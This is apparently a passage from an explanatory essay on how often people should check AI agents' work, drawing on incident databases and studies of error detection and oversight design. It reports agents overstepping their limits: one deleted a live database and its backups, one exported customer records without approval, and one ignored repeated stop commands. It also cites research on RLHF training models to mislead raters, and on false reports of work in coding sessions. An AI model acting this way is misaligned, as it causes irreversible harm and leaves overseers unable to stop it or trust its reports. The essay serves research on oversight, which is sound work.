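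In 54 of these 60, the system was working with high autonomy: it took the lead, and people only delegated, approved or observed. Those 54 are 22% of the 242 high-autonomy incidents in the collection, and the other 6 are about 1% of the remaining 453. The databases depend on what journalists and others chose to report, so these shares don't show how often the problem occurs in everyday use, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that they do. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so newer products and uses may explain part of the difference.

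In one of the 54 cases, a coding agent working on a routine task deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records in response to a deceptive request. The system didn't ask for approval before the export and logged it only after the data had left. In both cases, a user who planned to interrupt would have been too late, but a prompt before the action would at least have given them a chance to refuse.

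In 152 incidents, an error affected later actions or other people before anyone detected it. An incident could belong to more than one category, but failures that people overlooked clearly outnumber those they saw too late, at least among the cases that became public.

In another 42 incidents, someone recognised the problem but could not regain control. In one, a director at Meta who worked on AI alignment saw an agent start deleting the emails in her inbox. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

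## Which reasons for checking remain as models improve

Checking the expense sheet after every fourth receipt suits an agent that gets 91% of its steps right. A better agent would need fewer checks, but some researchers expect people to keep reviewing agents' work however good the models become. Whether an agent that hardly ever made an error would still need checks depends partly on what the checks are for.

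### Two arguments about better models

The case for checking less often has three premises:

1. As models improve, agents make fewer errors.
2. The purpose of a check is to catch errors.
3. The fewer errors there are to catch, the less a check is worth.

If all three hold, users should check better agents less often.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reached a different conclusion after watching people change their minds during live runs. They expect user review to remain critical "even as models improve". They don't set out their reasoning in steps, but it appears to be this:

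1. Whether the work is right depends on what the user will accept.
2. What users will accept often changes once they have seen some of the work.
3. A better model does not stop users from changing their minds.

The user would then have to keep reviewing the work even if the agent never made an error by the standard it was given.

Both conclusions could be true. The woman with the receipts could stop comparing amounts because the agent no longer misreads them, and still look over the sheet to decide whether she wants a separate line for breakfast.

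### Better agents and longer tasks

Zhou and colleagues used their scheduling model to calculate how the best number of checks changes with per-step reliability. They simulated a 16-step image-editing task, with no people involved, and varied the reliability from 0.60 to 0.99. At 0.70 or below, the model schedules a check at nearly every step. The number of checks falls quickly above 0.80, and at 0.99 only the check at the end remains.

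The agents that Zhou and colleagues tried fall in the upper part of that range, with a reliability of 0.875 to 0.93 per step. This fits the success rates of about 30% that they cite for current agents on multi-step tests, since a reliability of 0.9 per step gives a 35% chance of completing ten steps. But the models they name are GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, so newer agents may need fewer checks than these figures suggest.

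However, the result at 0.99 depends on the length of the task. An agent with this reliability completes 16 steps without error 85% of the time, but 200 steps only 13% of the time. The last column of the table applies the scheduling model to a 200-step task, using the timings from the expense example.

| Per-step reliability | No error in 16 steps | No error in 200 steps | Best interval between checks over 200 steps |
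|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 22% | Almost never | About 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 85% | 13% | About 12 steps |
| 0.999 | 98% | 82% | About 40 steps |

If people give better agents longer tasks, they may therefore need to make as many checks as before. To keep the chance of a flawless run the same, the error rate per step has to fall by the same factor as the task's length increases. A task of 200 steps is 12.5 times as long as one of 16, so the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08%. Even then, the best number of checks would rise from one to four or five, because the best interval between checks grows only with the square root of the time between errors. A lower error rate justifies fewer checks per step, but the number of checks a run needs also depends on its length.

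These intervals are for an agent that never repairs an error. Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired about half of their errors, and such agents would need fewer checks.

The user also has to know how reliable her agent is. One participant in the 48-person experiment compared the agent to a new employee, who should show intermediate steps until they have done the task correctly several times. But several successes are weak evidence. An agent with a per-step reliability of 0.97 produces three flawless twelve-receipt sheets in a row about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that reliability is at least 0.99, a user would have to check about 300 steps without finding an error, or 25 sheets. For 0.999, she would need about 3,000 steps, or 250 sheets. (This assumes that errors are independent and that she misses none.)

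She could rely on published test results instead, but Zhou and colleagues warn that agents can look better on selected test tasks than they are in ordinary use. They expect checks on very reliable agents to mainly help keep users' trust in line with the agent's performance. Occasional checks can partly do this because they can reveal a sharp decline, for example after a website changes its layout, though they can't distinguish a reliability of 0.99 from 0.999. If reliability drops to 0.9 per receipt, a twelve-receipt sheet has a 72% chance of containing an error.

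### Rare errors are easier to miss

The calculations so far assume that a user notices errors equally well however rare they are. Research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. They were also quicker to decide that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

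Researchers have since found the low-prevalence effect outside the laboratory too. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, and drivers notice hazards less often when hazards are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

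How far this applies to checking an agent's work depends partly on why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to hasty responses and reports that letting people correct themselves easily reduces them. A user who reviews a sheet at her own pace can usually go back, so she may do better than the participants in the original experiment. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, instead attributes the misses to drifting attention. If so, being able to go back would help less, because a user whose mind has wandered has no reason to think she missed anything.

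Other remedies have mostly not helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to improve detection of rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was mixing in short periods when targets were common and participants received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

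False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. Suppose an agent with a per-step reliability of 0.999 fills in 1,000 sheets of twelve receipts each. About 12 sheets will contain an error. A user with the weaker rates from the first section (a hit rate of 39% and a false alarm rate of 8%) would catch about five of these and reject about 79 correct sheets. She would probably conclude that her checks were a waste of time.

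No study appears to have varied how often an agent makes errors and measured how many its users catch. The closest evidence comes from people labelling data for AI systems. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rarer. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced the misses, but not in one experiment when 10% of cases were positive, because individuals there missed more than half of the positive cases. If three people each independently miss 55% of the rare cases, a majority vote misses 57%.

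The study concerns labels, and an agent's user can draw on more evidence than a labeller looking at one item. Still, the effect is a reason to doubt the hit rates in earlier sections. Half of the answers in the controlled Magentic-UI study were wrong, and two thirds of the tasks in the programming experiment had some defect. People who use a reliable agent see far fewer errors and may notice a smaller share of them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers each met just one planted command, and only 13.6% of the commands were caught. No group met many, so the experiment can't show whether rarity was the cause.

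In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users become complacent. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

How carefully people check may depend on their expectations as well as their experience. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The odds of saying it makes mistakes often were almost four times lower among those who found it very or extremely useful than among those who did not find it useful. Whether people used it made no detectable difference to those odds. If people look less carefully for errors they don't expect, those who find AI most useful could be the least careful, but these answers don't show how anyone checks an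 agent's work.

### Can worse detection cancel out better work?

Users can end up with fewer undetected errors even when their hit rate falls, if the agent improves enough. Suppose an agent's per-step reliability on a twelve-step task rises from 0.91 to 0.99, while the user's hit rate falls from 65% to 30%. Before the improvement, 68% of runs are wrong and she misses 35% of those, or about 24% of all runs. Afterwards, 11% are wrong and she misses 70% of those, or about 8% of all runs. Even if she caught none of the wrong runs after the improvement, the undetected errors would affect 11% of runs, still fewer than the original 24%.

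A smaller improvement or a longer task can reverse the result.

| Per-step reliability | Steps | Hit rate | Wrong runs | Wrong runs that pass, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 12 | 65% | 68% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 12 | 30% | 46% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 12 | 30% | 11% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 30% | 39% | 28% |

The drop to 30% is invented and much larger than the one Wolfe and colleagues found. The size of the drop matters most when the agent has improved only a little.

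Worse detection also makes each check less useful. In the example, wrong runs become six times rarer when reliability rises from 0.91 to 0.99, but the chance that a check finds a wrong run falls by a factor of 13, from 44% to 3.4%. The low-prevalence effect is therefore, if anything, a reason to replace the checks with better ones rather than keep the same ones. For example, a program that compares each total with the card statement doesn't get worse at finding errors when they are rare.

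### Training on human approval

The errors that remain may also be harder to see because of how developers train models. Part of this training makes models more likely to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly, and raters can penalise only the errors they notice.

Suppose people notice 65 of every 100 errors an agent makes, and training removes nine tenths of the errors they notice but none of the others. The agent would then make 41.5 errors for every 100 it made before. People would notice 6.5 of them, so their hit rate would fall from 65% to 16%, but they would still miss 35. Users would be no worse off, but someone who judged the agent by the errors she noticed would think its errors had fallen by 90%, when they had fallen by 58.5%.

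Training could teach models to make wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on people's ratings. People judged answers to reading questions and programming problems within a few minutes. They accepted wrong answers more often after the models had been trained this way, although the models had not become better at the tasks.

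This study shows that people can approve of incorrect answers, but it looked at finished answers from older models, and people with more time might have caught more errors. Newer evidence is indirect. Park and colleagues found that readers were less likely to report an error when the wording was confident, so a model could gain approval through tone alone. Tang and colleagues found that false reports make up a growing share of the problems in coding sessions. This is also consistent with training on approval, but the share may have grown because developers fixed other problems faster.

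Training on results that software can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, avoids the need to please a rater. But it can leave errors that the tests don't cover. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* faced such errors and resolved fewer than half of them.

### Does a change of mind call for a check?

Nobody knows how often users' standards change in ordinary work. Even if they change often, it is unclear what kind of review those changes require.

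An agent could ask users what they want instead of waiting for them to review its work. Two participants in the live Magentic-UI study wanted the agent to ask all its questions in a single interruption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues doubt that an agent could ask about every choice, including whether to trust a particular source, and they leave open how it should decide which choices justify an interruption.

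Models could plausibly get better at this decision and at predicting what a user will say, which weakens the premise that improvement makes no difference. A model that knows the employer's expense rules could ask about breakfast before entering the first hotel bill, and the user would then have no reason to change her mind when she sees the sheet. The model could less easily anticipate a preference she forms only when she sees a menu, but it could show her the menu and ask. She would then be making a choice rather than checking the agent's work.

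Many changes can also wait until the end. Suppose a run takes 20 minutes, and there is a 30% chance that seeing the work will make the user want all of it done differently. If she looks after five minutes, she avoids 15 minutes of wasted work in those cases, or 4.5 minutes on average. That is worth a one-minute look if she is waiting for the result. If a newer agent does the same work ten times faster, an equally early look saves 27 seconds on average, which is less than it costs. (These figures are invented, and assume that an early look would reveal the change of mind.)

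Waiting to check works only if the agent can make the changes the user then asks for. Magentic-UI had trouble backtracking and adapting to new requests. Two participants asked it to use the prices for local residents, and it did so for neither. Others wanted to return to one step, change it and let the agent continue from there. These problems are good reasons to check Magentic-UI early, but they are weak support for checking early as models improve, because a better agent could overcome them.

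The most basic objection is that giving new instructions is not verification. A user who adds fries to her order hasn't found an error in it. She needs to see the menu, but she doesn't need to examine the agent's clicks, and it doesn't matter how often she catches errors.

In practice, the two activities overlap. In the controlled study of finished runs, three participants disagreed with assumptions the display listed and said they would have changed them in their own work. Three participants also wanted to edit the requirements or assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. They discovered what they wanted by looking at the agent's work. A user with a new standard may have to recheck lines she has already approved, but a reliable agent can apply the new standard to those lines without her help.

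The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues draw. Users will still have to make choices that depend on their own preferences, and they should make them before the agent takes a step they can't reverse. They will sometimes need to see options or partial results first. For this purpose, a short list of the choices the agent has made may be more useful than a full record of its actions.

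### Fewer checks on more consequential steps

As errors become rarer, checking remains worthwhile only when it could prevent a large loss. Suppose a check costs the user one dollar of her time. If the twelve-step agent has a reliability of 0.91 per step and her hit rate is 65%, the check catches an error 44% of the time, so it pays for itself if the error would cost her at least 2.27 dollars. If reliability rises to 0.99 and her hit rate is 30%, the check catches an error 3.4% of the time, and the error would have to cost at least 29 dollars. With that higher threshold, she could stop checking grocery orders but continue to check flight bookings.

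*When Agents Act Unwatched* reaches a similar recommendation through a different argument. It describes a "reduced-supervision paradox" in which agents are useful because people don't watch them, but the less people watch, the more depends on the permissions, records and stopping points built into the product. The paper suggests that products group low-risk actions together and stop for approval before the first consequential change, rather than asking constantly. The request should state exactly what will change. For example, before buying a plane ticket, the agent should show the itinerary, final price, travellers and cancellation terms. If it only asks "Shall I proceed?", the user has to find these details herself.

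The paper also argues for stronger checks when damage is harder to repair. A snapshot can restore a changed file, but it can't recall a sent message. An airline might refund a wrong ticket without restoring the original seat. When repair is impossible, the paper recommends more evidence and a more independent review before the agent acts, however reliable the agent generally is.

Concentrating checks on consequential steps has a weakness, because a step may be correct in itself but rest on an earlier error. For example, a claim may go to the right office but include the wrong hotel bill. The check has to cover the work the step depends on, so fewer checks can mean that each one takes longer.

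It also requires someone to know in advance which steps are consequential. Deleting a file or paying for a flight is easy to recognise as consequential, but choosing which source to trust for a medical question may matter just as much and looks like any other step.

### Moving some of the work to builders and deployers

A user isn't responsible for things she has no means of checking, even if the software improves. Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them should share the work of oversight. They say a user can intervene effectively only if she understands the agent's limits, can see what it is doing and has enough control over it. A pause button doesn't help her understand the agent's limits or see what it is doing.

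Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tested coding agents on research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent them all, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. The fly it used happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the problem only when they examined how the agent had worked.

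The example shows another reason for checking that would remain even if wrong answers became rarer. In science, a correct number obtained by an invalid method is not an acceptable result, because the method would fail on other data. This may not matter to an ordinary user who wants one correct answer, but it should matter to a laboratory that plans to use the agent hundreds of times.

In a second case, the lead researcher checked whether an agent was analysing leg movements sensibly by looking at a simple plot of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately. He could spot a serious error at a glance. But if the agent moved data between two programming languages that number items differently, every label could shift by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. The plot works because an expert chose what to show, but he would have to look for errors like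 this shift in another way.

Passi and Singh recommend that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and adjust the amount of detail to the task and the user's expertise. They say deployers should give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, secure access to its records before anything goes wrong, and decide in advance how staff will report failures. These proposals are sensible responses to the problems seen in the laboratory, but Passi and Singh don't test whether they help people catch more errors. Links to evidence have not always helped. Users caught no more wrong answers with the new Magentic-UI display, which had such links, than with the old one.

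There are also limits to how much checking others can take over from the user. A builder can make an agent compare totals with a card statement, and an employer can supply the expense rules, so the woman with the receipts doesn't have to do either. But neither can decide what she wants from a holiday. Someone who uses an agent at home also has no deployer to provide training or a second reviewer.

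A user would often struggle to find out how much of the checking a product does for her. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Of these documents, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use and 37 clearly described its monitoring or activity records. Only 6 clearly explained where the agent would stop for a check, 4 showed that the validator was independent of the agent, and 2 described how to recover from a harmful action. One researcher did most of the coding of the documents, and no independent second coder confirmed it. The products may also have safeguards that the documents don't mention, but a user who doesn't know about them has no basis for checking less.
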